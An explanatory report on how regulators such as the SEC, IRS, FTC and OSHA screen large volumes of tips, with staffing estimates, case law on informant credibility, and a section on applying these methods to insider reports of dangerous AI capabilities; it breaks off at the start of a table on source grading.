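# How regulators screen large numbers of tips and judge technical claims, including reports of dangerous AI capabilities

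## What happens to a report sent to a regulator

Regulators learn about much wrongdoing from people outside the agency, such as employees, customers and researchers. Someone at the agency reads each report and decides whether anybody will look into it further. There are usually far more reports than people to read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received 53,753 reports in fiscal year 2025, according to *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*, a summary by the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The SEC's central screening office had about 18 people working on them in 2021, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips Complaints and Referrals Program* (2021).

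Regulators triage incoming reports, deciding whether to act on each one and, if so, who should examine it and how soon. The screening unit is the staff who read reports first and choose which ones go to investigators.

### Who writes, and what they can know

The SEC keeps tips, complaints and referrals in one central database and calls each entry a TCR. A tip is information about a possible violation, and the sender may not have lost anything. A complaint comes from someone with a grievance, typically an investor who wants money back. Tips and complaints arrive through the same web form and can overlap, but the difference affects where they are sent. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), complaints about an investor's private financial affairs usually go to an investor-education office rather than to investigators.

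A referral comes from another organisation or from another part of the same one. The SEC receives referrals from stock exchanges, state regulators and foreign agencies, and from its own examiners after they inspect a firm. Someone with professional training has normally reviewed the matter before referring it, and an exchange may have run its own investigation. Tips and complaints from the public arrive without this review.

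The sender's position also limits what the report can contain. An insider, meaning someone who knows of the matter through working for or with the organisation reported, has seen events or papers that outsiders cannot see. SEC officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that insiders can save investigators time by directing them to useful documents or explaining how a practice works (GAO, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026).

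A customer sees the result of a practice but rarely its cause, so one customer's report is weak evidence. Thousands of reports naming the same firm are much stronger evidence, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, works largely on that principle. It logged 845,806 reports of imposter scams in 2024, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that the database collects such reports without confirming them. The FTC and its law-enforcement partners search these reports for trends and targets, but the FTC does not resolve individual cases.

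Outside analysts, such as short sellers, academics and security researchers, work from public data or their own tests, so most of what they send is inference. The regulator has to judge the argument, and knowing that the writer is honest helps little.

### From receipt to closure

The International Organization for Standardization's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. In practice, agencies split the work into smaller steps. Suppose an accountant at a listed company believes that her employer books sales before the goods leave the warehouse, and she decides to tell the SEC.

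**Receipt.** She fills in the SEC's web form and can attach documents. The SEC also takes reports by telephone, email, fax and post. She must name at least one subject (a person, company, website or social media account), describe the alleged wrongdoing, and state whether she is filing under the whistleblower programme, which pays awards. Her own name is optional, according to the SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020). To file anonymously under the programme, she needs a lawyer to submit the report for her.

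**Logging.** The database stores the form and returns a unique submission number. From then on it records every assignment, note and decision, with the time and the user. Staff may add to the record but leave the original submission as it was. Software checks the format of some fields, for instance that a telephone number consists of digits. Nobody checks the substance at this point: the SEC's *Enforcement Applications Platform (EAP) Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2025) acknowledges that the agency does not validate information when it first collects it, and that quality depends mainly on the submitter. (The same document defines a TCR as a "credible" allegation, which is odd, since every submission enters the database before anyone has judged its credibility.)

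The report first goes to the inbox of designated staff. An AI tool now summarizes reports and identifies those about cryptocurrency. Staff then assess how reliable each report seems, how detailed it is, and whether it describes a potential violation of the securities laws. They can judge all three from the text and its attachments, without gathering more information about the company.

**Enrichment.** Next the staff add what the agency already knows. They can search the database for earlier reports about the same company, search the case-management system for related investigations, and check whether examiners have an inspection open. An old tip from a warehouse manager, too vague to pursue when it came in, would make the accountant's report look much stronger. If judging the report's merit requires another division's expertise, the screening unit can send it there for help.

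Regulators have a limited number of investigators, so they rank the reports they receive. The SEC's manual lists considerations for opening a preliminary inquiry, including how egregious and how large the violation might be, how much investors could lose, whether the conduct is continuing, and whether another authority is better placed to act. Few of these concern how likely the report is to be true. A moderately convincing report of a huge, ongoing fraud can reasonably rank above a well-documented report of a small one that ended years ago.

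**Handover to investigators.** Complaints that appear "credible, probative, and substantive" usually go to enforcement staff at headquarters, in a regional office or in a specialised unit. If staff are already investigating the company, the report goes to them. A complaint within another agency's jurisdiction should go to that agency. Enforcement staff who receive a report may open what the SEC calls a matter under inquiry, a preliminary look that they should generally close or convert into an investigation within sixty days. The bar for opening one is deliberately low because the inquiry is meant to gather the facts that the report lacks.

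**Closure.** The screening unit can instead close the report and recommend no further action. Its entry remains searchable until the retention period ends, so it can still serve as background for a later report.

**Feedback.** The accountant receives a confirmation page and her number, and possibly nothing else for years. SEC staff should not tell complainants whether an investigation exists or will begin. If the agency brings a case that ends in sanctions above $1 million, it posts a public notice and she may apply for an award. The silence protects the investigation and anyone a report wrongly accuses. She can send more information, but she cannot tell whether the first reader misunderstood her or whether more is needed.

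### Two errors and three kinds of report

A screening unit can err by passing on a false report (a false alarm) or dropping a true one (a miss). A false alarm uses up investigators' time and can put an innocent firm through an inquiry, while a miss lets the harm continue.

The agency also learns more about its false alarms than about the true reports it misses. Investigators know when they have found nothing, but when someone closes a true report at first reading, the agency discovers the mistake only if the wrongdoing comes to light some other way. An agency that tunes its screening to the errors it can see will tend to reduce false alarms and let misses grow.

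Whatever the threshold, the unit tries to distinguish three kinds of report. A sound report describes something real and serious. Noise contains no usable information, such as duplicates, speculation, automated submissions and matters outside the agency's remit. SEC officials told GAO that two individuals sent more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and the agency uses CAPTCHA-style tests to keep out automated filings. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, received hundreds of purely speculative claims in 2023 and judged that the burden of handling them far outweighed their value. A trained reader can often recognise noise quickly, so the burden comes mainly from its volume.

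A sincere misjudgment is a report made in good faith by someone who has misread what they saw. The accountant may not know that a customer signed a contract taking ownership of the goods while they were still in the warehouse, which could make the early booking lawful under the right conditions. Her report would then be wrong, even though it was honest, detailed and documented. Such reports have nearly everything a first reader looks for, so they can get much further through an agency's review than noise does.

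The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, holds that employees who report conduct they mistakenly thought unlawful are still protected from retaliation if their belief was reasonable and in good faith. A rule that protected only people who turned out to be right would also deter many people whose reports are correct, since few can be certain beforehand.

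### Credible, actionable and true

Screeners often use the words "credible", "actionable" and "true", which mean different things. A report is credible if the available evidence makes it likely enough to be true that it is worth checking. It is actionable if it falls within the agency's powers and is specific enough to follow up. It is true if what it describes happened, even if nobody can show that at the time.

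Each property can occur alone, as three invented messages to the SEC illustrate:

- *Credible only.* A hospital pharmacist gives her name, encloses a stock ledger and reports that a colleague is stealing drugs. The ledger supports her, but theft from a pharmacy is no matter for a securities regulator, and the missing boxes later turn up at another site.
- *Actionable only.* An anonymous writer alleges that a named company recorded a fictitious sale to a named customer in a given quarter. An investigator could follow that up at once. Public records show, however, that the customer had dissolved two years earlier and that the company reported no sales that quarter, and the writer made the story up.
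- *True only.* "My bosses are faking the accounts." The message names no company and offers no evidence. The bosses are in fact faking the accounts.

Screening can determine whether a report is actionable and estimate how credible it is, but finding out whether it is true takes an investigation. A reader could have prevented the miss on the third message only if the agency had some way to write back and ask for the company's name.

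### What four agencies offer the people who report

The terms an agency offers influence who comes forward and how much they will disclose. GAO compared four US agencies, which it chose by judgment to cover different approaches, so they are not a representative sample of regulators. All four use some form of confidentiality, but they differ considerably in how they handle awards, retaliation and anonymity.

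| Agency | Awards | Retaliation by employers | Confidentiality | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 10–30% of sanctions collected, in cases above $1 million | Investigates and penalises; cannot reverse a firing | Yes, with limits in court proceedings | Yes; whistleblowers must file through a lawyer |
| IRS | Generally 15–30% of proceeds collected, in larger cases | Does not investigate; OSHA takes these complaints | Yes, with limits in court proceedings | Accepted, but without any claim to an award |
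| OSHA | None | Investigates; can order reinstatement or back pay under some statutes | Only for certain witnesses | No, for retaliation complaints |
| FTC | None | No power to protect reporters | Yes, with limits in litigation | Yes |

The comparison includes OSHA mainly for its work on retaliation. It enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 federal laws. It cannot promise a complainant secrecy, because it has to examine what the employer did to that person. In fiscal year 2023, 891 cases had outcomes favourable to complainants. Of these, 868 were settlements, and OSHA itself found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in only 23 cases.

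Awards have clearly drawn people in. The IRS has paid over $1.4 billion since 2007, and the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. These are also the two agencies that complained to GAO about large numbers of submissions they could not use. But an agency can evidently have a volume problem without offering awards, since the FTC pays none and receives far more reports than the SEC does.

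Whistleblower laws in the United States generally cover particular industries or types of disclosure, so a person whose concern falls outside them may have to report with little legal protection or keep quiet. OSHA, for example, has no authority to investigate retaliation against someone who reported to the FTC. FTC officials have also described confidentiality agreements that require people to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement, which gives the target of an investigation time to prepare its answers.

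### When the report concerns an AI model

Employees of AI companies can be in that position, including those at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or develop a weapon. Developers often discover these abilities, which they may not have designed in, by testing a finished or half-finished model. Much of that testing happens inside the company before release.

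The people who test an AI model see the results first. A public authority depends on what the company chooses or is required to disclose, and on what outsiders can find once they have access to the model. Meanwhile, an employee may know that a model did something alarming in a test, or that the company based a reassuring public statement on superficial tests. Channels for reporting such concerns have opened since late 2025, and their staff will have to sort the reports they receive.

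Some of the SEC's routine should transfer with little change. A report about an AI model can have a number, a log and an unaltered original, as the accountant's did. Other parts fit badly. SEC staff first read a tip for a potential violation of law, but a model can have a dangerous capability even if no one has broken the law. Enrichment relies on filings, inspections and earlier tips, and an unreleased model may have left no record outside the company that built it. Invoices and contracts can settle whether a sale was real, but an engineer who sees a model do something frightening in a single test may be unable to tell whether it was a real ability, a fluke or a fault in the test.

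To work out which screening methods carry over to reports of dangerous AI capabilities, we can start with the SEC's experience handling tens of thousands of reports a year.

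## How the SEC ranks tens of thousands of tips

### One database, several ways in

The SEC built its central database after 2009, following its failure to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud. The database lets staff in one office see the tips received by all the others, provided that those tips are entered. SEC policy requires every employee who receives an allegation to enter it or forward it to a designated contact within a set time. When in doubt, employees should enter it.

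Reports submitted through the web form go directly into the database. Reports sent any other way get there only if someone at the agency recognises the allegation and passes it on. A member of the public could easily pick the wrong office. The accountant who suspects early booking of sales might have written to the SEC's investor-education office, or to its Ombudsman, who handles concerns about the agency itself and questions people want to discuss confidentially. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Actions May Be Needed To Improve Processes for Receiving Coordinating Investor Submissions*, suspected fraud is a matter for the Division of Enforcement.

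Few reports seem to go astray between offices, at least where auditors have looked. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2022) says that auditors reviewed 3,303 matters and found two that the investor-education office had failed to transfer to the database. *Findings Related to the Former SEC Ombudsman* (2022), from the same office, describes a more serious failure, uncovered in a later inquiry that began with anonymous allegations. Investigators concluded that a former Ombudsman had failed to enter reports that belonged in the database, had told staff to ask investors to file their own, and had misrepresented facts about the Ombudsman's office's practice in a written reply to auditors. Some of the investors may have filed again, but the screening unit had no way of knowing about those who gave up.

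A redesign of the database under a 2013 contract ran late and cost more than planned. The SEC Office of Inspector General attributed this to unacceptable work by the contractor and to too few people at the SEC and the contractor to deal with problems promptly. By October 2022 the screening unit had a new system.

### Early-stage and late-stage review

The Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's Division of Enforcement, reads every whistleblower tip that alleges a possible violation of the securities laws. Early-stage staff read the tips first and sort them roughly. Late-stage staff then review the remaining tips more closely and determine where each should go.

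According to an undated article in the National Law Review, at least two SEC attorneys evaluate each TCR. If that is right, no attorney can dismiss a report alone, which offers some protection against missing a valid tip when one of them is tired or unfamiliar with the subject. Staff can also contact the sender, or the sender's lawyer, if they need more information.

A tip that passes screening goes to headquarters, a specialist unit or one of the regional offices (there were eleven in 2021). Examiners can also use it to open an inspection of a regulated firm or to prepare for one already planned.

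In its report on fiscal year 2021, the SEC Office of the Whistleblower (2022), which runs the award programme, told potential whistleblowers that specific, credible and timely tips with supporting documents were more likely to reach investigators. It also published the subjects that senders chose from a list on the form. Senders apply these labels themselves and many fit badly, so the labels are of limited use for routing, and someone has to read each tip to find out what it concerns. That year, 2,185 of the 12,210 whistleblower tips, or 18%, fell into none of the listed categories.

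In its February 2021 audit, the SEC Office of Inspector General counted three full-time staff on early-stage triage, and thirteen full-time and two part-time staff on late-stage triage. Every report therefore went through the first three people, and the other fifteen worked on the reports those three passed on.

The auditors made five recommendations for strengthening the programme and questioned none of its spending. The Inspector General withheld passages from the public version of their report under the exemption in US freedom-of-information law for law-enforcement techniques. There is a reasonable case for this, since someone who knew exactly how the unit sorts reports could write one to pass, and a company could learn which kinds of complaint the agency tends to ignore. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the sorting works.

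### Two people and 12,000 tips

Counts of SEC tips vary depending on what they include. The total of 53,753 for fiscal 2025 covers all tips, complaints and referrals (TCRs). Whistleblower tips, which come only from people who ask to take part in the award programme, made up about 27,000 of these, or roughly half, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

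About 12,000 of those 27,000 tips came from two people. That is some 33 tips a day between them, weekends included. The same pair had sent over 14,000 in fiscal 2024 and nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2023. Subtracting their tips from the office's totals gives a different picture of demand:

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the two filers | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
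| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The total rose by 36% between 2023 and 2024 because of two people, while everyone else sent slightly fewer tips than before. In 2025 the total rose by only 8%, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, if the rounded figures are close to the exact ones. A manager who planned staffing from the published totals would have prepared for the 2024 surge and probably missed the wider increase in 2025.

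Tips may not have grown as steadily as is usually reported. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower received 6,911 tips in fiscal 2020 and 12,210 in fiscal 2021, a rise of about 76%. The 2021 total is higher than the adjusted totals for 2023 and 2024. Unless the same two people were already filing heavily in 2021, ordinary tips fell after that year and recovered only in 2025.

The pair may also have distorted the breakdown of tips by subject. Offering fraud, meaning fraud in the sale of securities to investors, rose from 16% of whistleblower tips in 2021 to 27% in 2025. The two filers supplied about 44% of the 2025 tips, more than any single category's share, so the categories they chose could account for the whole increase, though the frauds people encounter may also have changed. The SEC's annual report doesn't give a breakdown that excludes the two filers' tips.

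### How many minutes for each report

The staffing figures allow a rough estimate of how long an early-stage triager could spend on one report. If each of the three works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, and does nothing except triage, together they have 5,400 hours, or 324,000 minutes. If only one of them reads each report, dividing that total by a chosen number of reports gives the average time available for each.

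The audit appeared during fiscal 2021, so that year's volume is the natural one to use, although the auditors may have gathered their figures somewhat earlier. The unit had to read more than that year's 12,210 whistleblower tips. If those tips were about half of all TCRs, as in fiscal 2025, the total was about 24,300.

| Reports in the year | Number | Minutes each, with three readers |
|---|---|---|
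| Whistleblower tips only, fiscal 2020 | 6,911 | 47 |
| Whistleblower tips only, fiscal 2021 | 12,210 | 27 |
| All TCRs, fiscal 2021 (estimated) | about 24,300 | 13 |
| All TCRs, fiscal 2025, if the unit still had three early-stage readers | 53,753 | 6 |

Thirteen minutes per report is probably the fairest estimate for the time of the audit, though the real figure was lower because the estimate doesn't subtract meetings, training and sick leave. If two early-stage attorneys read every report, each would have less than seven minutes. If the second reader came from the late-stage staff, the early-stage attorney would still have thirteen.

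A trained reader may need only a minute to close a duplicate or a complaint about a parking fine. If half of all reports were like that, the average of 13 minutes would leave about 25 for each of the others. In that time, a reader could get through the accountant's description of her employer's sales and look at her main attachment, but couldn't compare a year of shipping records with the sales ledger. If her evidence lies in that comparison, she needs to have done it herself and put the result near the top of her report.

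Late-stage reviewers can work more slowly. The SEC had the equivalent of fourteen full-time late-stage reviewers (counting part-timers as half-time), who together had about 25,200 hours a year. If one report in four reached them (a share chosen purely for illustration), they could spend about four hours on each. An early-stage reader who passes on a doubtful report therefore commits far more of the unit's time than the first reading took. That creates pressure to close the report, though it may be true and have had only a quarter of an hour's review.

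The same arithmetic suggests that the two high-volume filers distort the statistics more than they add to the workload, provided that staff recognise their tips quickly. Reading 12,000 tips takes 200 hours at one minute each, about a ninth of one person's year, and 1,200 hours at six minutes each, or two-thirds of a year. Most of the time saved comes from recognising the sender, but a reader who closes a tip because of the sender's name has not judged its contents, and one of the 12,000 might be true.

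### Staff and software since the audit

The SEC Office of Inspector General expected more tips, and its December 2022 report, *SEC's Whistleblower Program*, made eight recommendations, partly to prepare the award programme for growth. It is hard to tell whether the Office of Market Intelligence, which screens the tips, has grown, because the whistleblower office's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives no staffing figure for it. The six-minute figure in the table is therefore based on a head count that is more than four years old.

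The SEC has lost staff elsewhere since the start of 2025. Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews*, a blog post about an Inspector General's report, states that 27 of the 299 people in the SEC's disclosure-review programme, which checks companies' public filings, took voluntary early retirement. These people don't screen tips, so the figure is weak evidence about the unit that does. Their departure could still slow that unit down, because it sends reports to other divisions when it needs their expertise and might ask specialists in company filings about an accounting complaint.

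Software may offset some of this. The SEC Office of Inspector General acknowledged in 2022 that the unit used analytics, but warned that the programme still relied on staff to enter the right data into its systems. The AI tool now summarises reports and picks out those about cryptocurrency, but as far as the SEC has described it, it does not rank them by merit.

A summary could still affect which reports get further review. A reader with only a few minutes will probably start with the summary, and may stop there if it makes the report look weak. Suppose the accountant explains on page nine that the warehouse released the goods a month after the sale appeared in the books, but the summary mentions only that she is unhappy with her employer's accounting. The full report remains in the database, but the first reader may close it before reaching page nine. To find out how often that happens,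 the SEC would need to have people read a sample of full reports without the summaries, then compare their decisions with those of readers who had them.

### What the SEC's defences filter out

The SEC has several ways to reduce the burden of useless submissions. One is a CAPTCHA-style test, a small puzzle that a person can solve easily and a simple program cannot. It is a sensible defence against scripts that submit thousands of forms overnight, but it does not check whether the contents are true or even make sense. A determined person can solve the puzzle as often as necessary and paste in text that a program wrote. The SEC also accepts reports by post and fax, which bypass the test.

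The two high-volume filers show how exposed this leaves the agency. The SEC has not publicly explained how they submit so many tips.

Since 2020 the Commission, the SEC's governing body, has been able to bar someone permanently from the whistleblower programme after three frivolous claims for awards. People can claim an award only once the SEC has won a case, and a claim counts towards a bar if the Commission finds it frivolous or finds no plausible connection between the person's tip and the case. The rule therefore doesn't apply to someone who sends thousands of worthless tips but never claims an award.

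Before the Commission issued its first permanent bars under the rule in September 2021, it had received hundreds of frivolous award applications. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower hoped the bars would deter others from filing them. According to GAO, SEC officials said that numerous unconnected claims on the same case can delay payment to the people who deserve it. This worried them because the prospect of quick payment gives people more reason to come forward. The rule most directly helps honest claimants and the staff who process awards, and does little for the triagers in the Office of Market Intelligence, who read the tips.

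The Commission barred five people in fiscal 2025. The SEC Office of the Whistleblower did not say in its annual report whether the two high-volume filers were among them. A barred person can still submit tips through the web form, which is open to all tippers, "whether they elect whistleblower status or not", according to the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024). Because a bar only removes the chance of an award, it would probably stop someone who files for the money but do little about someone who files out of conviction or compulsion.

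The SEC can also reject weak award claims with less work than before, though this too reduces work only after triage is finished. The 2020 rules allow a short procedure for straightforward denials, for instance when an application is late or when investigators never received the person's information. The whistleblower office issued 69 preliminary decisions this way in fiscal 2021 and 198 in fiscal 2025.

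Another requirement may indirectly discourage some weak tips. To earn an award, a person must supply original information. Someone who works from public sources must add their own analysis, and it must reveal something the SEC could not reasonably have inferred from the public facts. Press clippings alone do not qualify, even if the agency had never seen them. People who know this have less reason to forward newspaper articles, but they may have more reason to stretch the facts into a theory, which takes longer to read.

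Simple duplicates are easier to prevent. The whistleblower office asks people not to submit a tip online and then mail a paper copy, because duplicates make work for intake staff and delay processing. Most people who do this presumably want to be sure their report has arrived, so an immediate confirmation number should help.

### Speculative claims at the IRS

The IRS struggles with speculative claims, hundreds of them in 2023, rather than with one or two people filing thousands. Its numbers are much smaller than the SEC's, but it does more work on each claim. According to GAO, the IRS whistleblower office spends significant resources responding to people who make speculative claims. The SEC generally doesn't reply to tipsters, so it can close a poor tip after only reading it.

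The IRS also asks more of people at the start. Anyone who wants one of the larger awards must give a name and sign the claim under penalty of perjury. These conditions should put off people who would knowingly lie, but they do much less to discourage speculation. Someone who sees a neighbour's new boat and infers unpaid taxes can sign honestly, because they believe the claim even though they have no evidence for it.

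None of the SEC's defences would solve this. A CAPTCHA would not stop the neighbour, and neither would a limit on repeated claims, since he may only ever file once. A form might help if it required him to say how he knows and rejected claims not based on a document, conversation or event. IRS officials told GAO in September 2025 that they were refining their intake and initial analysis to process new claims more efficiently, though GAO gives no details.

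The IRS's results also show why the number of successful tips is a poor measure of a screening system. The IRS made 179 awards in fiscal 2021 and only 105 in fiscal 2024, but the money it recovered in cases with awards almost doubled, from about $245 million to $475 million. Awards come years after the original tip, so neither figure measures how well staff screened claims in the year the figure was published.

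### What happens to the tips that get through

The SEC's annual report for fiscal 2025 does not give the share of tips that led to an investigation or the number that the unit closed without action.

In its report on fiscal 2021, the SEC Office of the Whistleblower said it was tracking over 1,300 matters in which a whistleblower's tip had either caused staff to open an inquiry or investigation or gone to staff already working on one. The office had received more than 52,400 whistleblower tips since August 2011. Dividing the first number by the second gives a crude estimate that about 2.5% of tips led to an inquiry or investigation or were passed to an existing one.

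That figure could be wrong in either direction. The 1,300 were matters that the office was tracking at the time, so the count may leave out older ones that had already ended. It also includes tips that staff forwarded for use in an existing investigation, whether or not they proved useful, and several tips may concern the same matter. The estimate supports little more than the view that a small minority of tips reach investigators. It doesn't show that the other 97.5% were false, since some may have been true but too vague, too minor or outside the SEC's powers.

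Award counts are another partial measure of how many tips are useful. The SEC gave awards to 39 people in fiscal 2020 and 48 in fiscal 2025, while whistleblower tips roughly quadrupled. These figures don't show that the extra tips were worthless, because most people who received awards in 2025 had submitted their tips years earlier, and many useful tips never qualify for an award, for example because the sanctions came to less than $1 million.

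According to the whistleblower office, about 56% of the people who received awards in fiscal 2021 had caused staff to open an investigation or inspection, and the other 44% had contributed significantly to work already under way. A measure that counted only new investigations would miss much of the benefit of tips. Late information can matter a great deal if it explains a document that investigators have but do not understand.

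About 60% of these recipients were current or former insiders. Whether insiders send better tips depends on their share of all tips, which the office did not publish alongside the award figures. If that share were also 60%, insiders would succeed no more often than outsiders. Outsiders can succeed. Eight awards that year rested at least partly on a whistleblower's own analysis, including one of $110 million, then the second largest in the programme's history.

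It is harder to tell whether tips improve enforcement. The SEC's annual reports describe some that did. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, identified witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. The SEC had collected no money when it decided the claim, so it paid the whistleblower nothing. The case is good evidence that a tip can improve an investigation, but it does not show how often this happens, because the SEC selects its examples from the successes.

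Comparing investigations with and without whistleblowers could also overstate the value of tips. Screeners pass on the stronger reports, and employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, so investigations that began with a tip might end in larger penalties even if the tip contributed little. A researcher would have to compare cases that looked equally serious when they began, which is difficult to do from public records.

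The SEC does not publish the total sanctions that resulted from tips. Officials told GAO that such figures could allow people to work out which cases involved a whistleblower, and an employer might then identify the person. GAO instead used the $2.2 billion that the SEC had paid in awards to estimate a range. The sanctions collected would be about $7.3 billion if every award had been 30% of the money collected, the legal maximum, and about $22 billion if every award had been 10%, the minimum.

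## What makes a report credible before it has been checked

A first reader has perhaps a quarter of an hour to estimate how likely a report is to be true, using the text, the attachments and whatever the agency already knows. It helps to split that estimate into four questions:

- *Sincerity:* does the reporter believe what they wrote?
- *Access:* were they in a position to see or hear it?
- *Competence:* can they interpret what they saw?
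- *Fit:* does the content agree with other information?

David Schum, a scholar of evidence, similarly split the credibility of testimony into veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity, as the blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* explains. Veracity means sincerity. Objectivity is whether a witness formed a belief from the evidence or from what they expected to find, and observational sensitivity is how well they could perceive the event. This works well for a witness to a car crash, but people who write to regulators often describe things that nobody can see directly, such as whether a sale was genuine, so regulators need to judge their ability to interpret separately.

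### How each can fail alone

An informant can appear to have access and expertise and still be lying. One informant, code-named Curveball, said he had worked as a chemical engineer in support of Iraq's biological weapons programme. Such a job would have given him access and the training to understand what he saw, and his story matched what Western governments already suspected. He had made up his claims, but they became a significant part of the evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

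An honest and capable person who passes on hearsay lacks access to the facts. Suppose an accountant in a company's Ohio office hears from a colleague that the Texas office records sales early. She knows the accounting rules, and sales in Texas did jump last quarter. But she has never seen the Texas books, so her report is only as reliable as her colleague, whom the regulator has not met.

A sincere misjudgment is a failure of competence. The accountant at the listed company was honest, had read the records herself and told a story that fitted the company's results, but she would be wrong if a storage contract she had never heard of made the early booking lawful. Competence here means the ability to interpret one particular thing, so very able people can lack it. For example, a good engineer may watch an AI model complete a hacking exercise without knowing that the solution was in its training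 data.

Judging a report by its fit with what the agency already believes counts against a true report whenever the agency is mistaken. Suppose a payroll clerk tells a regulator that forty of her company's employees do not exist. She is honest, runs the payroll and knows what a false entry looks like, but the agency's inspectors visited last month and met all forty. Either she has made a mistake that the agency cannot see, or the company hired forty people to pose as employees for the day.

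A screener who records whether the doubt is about the reporter's access or their competence lets the next reader know what to do, which a rating of "weak" alone does not. If the doubt is about access, someone can ask the reporter how they know, and if it is about competence, a specialist should read the report.

### Informants' tips in American courts

Judges in the United States have long had to decide whether an informant's tip justifies a search warrant. A warrant requires probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), police officers had sworn that a credible person had given them reliable information about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court found this inadequate because the judge needed to know some of the circumstances behind the informant's conclusion, and some reason to think that the informant was credible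 or his information reliable. Lawyers call these requirements "basis of knowledge" and "veracity", and they correspond roughly to access and sincerity.

The US Supreme Court applied the test to a gambling case in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). FBI agents had followed William Spinelli on five days and once saw him enter an apartment that had two telephones. An informant told them that Spinelli was taking bets on those two numbers. The agents called the informant reliable but did not explain why, or how he knew about the betting. The Court noted that the informant could have picked up a tip with so little detail from a chance remark in a bar. The surveillance added almost nothing, because plenty of innocent people visit apartments and have two telephones.

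The justices accepted that detail could make up for a missing account of how the informant knew. Their benchmark was *Draper v. United States* (1959), in which a paid informant named Hereford predicted that a man would arrive in Denver by train from Chicago, on one of two mornings, carrying three ounces of heroin. Hereford also described the man's clothes and quick walk. Police met the train and found someone who matched.

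The Court abandoned the two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter about a couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer claimed that they sold drugs for a living, that Sue was about to drive their car to Florida and leave it there to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it home. A detective found that Lance had a reservation on a flight to West Palm Beach. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a motel room registered to Sue, and drive north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a warrant on these facts, and when the couple got home, police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

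The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter met neither requirement. The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone would not have justified a warrant, but it reversed the decision and told judges to weigh the "totality of the circumstances". Veracity and basis of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. An informant with an unusually good record does not always have to explain how he knows something. A tip from someone with doubtful motives carries more weight if it gives an explicit, detailed description of something he saw himself.

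The majority relied heavily on the writer's correct predictions. It reasoned that a stranger could not easily have foreseen the couple's travel plans, and that a person who knew those plans might well know about the drugs. It conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent could also have known about the trip. The predictions are therefore good evidence that the writer knew the couple's plans but much weaker evidence that the writer was sincere, since a spiteful neighbour could have described a real trip and invented its purpose.

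Justice Stevens dissented, partly because the writer had wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home after leaving the car. She drove north with her husband instead. Under the predicted plan, one of them would always have been in Bloomingdale, perhaps to guard the drugs that the writer said were in their basement. In fact both were over a thousand miles away. The majority replied that it had never required informants to be infallible, which seems right for a screener too, since honest witnesses often get details wrong. Stevens also suspected that what the police found later had influenced his colleagues' view of the tip. An agency that reviews its old decisions runs the same risk, because a tip that led to a famous case looks more credible afterwards than it did when it arrived.

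Accurate details do not make a report credible if anyone could have supplied them. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found a gun in his pocket. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the search was unlawful, because the caller had described only what any passer-by could see and had given no sign of knowing about a hidden weapon. The report was true, but the officers had no good reason to believe it when they acted. The Court left open whether a danger as grave as a bomb could justify a search without one. Similarly, a tipster who correctly names a company's auditor and finance director could have found both names in the annual report, but one who correctly predicts the day the company will restate its accounts probably has a source inside.

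Opening a preliminary inquiry intrudes much less than searching a home, so a regulator can act on weaker evidence than a judge can. Both of the Court's approaches are still useful. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Gates*, defended the older test, arguing that it structured the judge's inquiry and made the findings more accurate. A screener can get that structure by answering the questions one at a time and in writing, and can then follow *Gates* in letting a strong answer offset a weak one.

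Neither approach deals properly with competence. In a 1978 Illinois case, an informant with a proven record had seen a white powder that an occupant told him was cocaine. The court threw out the warrant because nothing indicated how he could tell cocaine from sugar or salt. The majority in *Gates* cited the decision as an example of excessive rigidity. They were probably right, since the man had seen cocaine many times and a laboratory could quickly identify the powder.

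Financial wrongdoing is harder to recognise. In *Jaben v. United States* (1965), which Brennan quoted, the Court said that "A saw narcotics in B's possession" is informative in a way that "A saw B file a false tax return" is not. To know that the return is false, someone has to reconstruct the taxpayer's income from many facts that reveal little individually. A screener reading about company accounts or AI models therefore cannot assume, as judges in drug cases mostly can, that the informant is competent to recognise what they report.

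### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence services use a scheme, often called the Admiralty code, that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. An officer gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The table combines the US Army's descriptions of the letters, from *Intelligence source and information reliability*, with the number scale that NATO uses.

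| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
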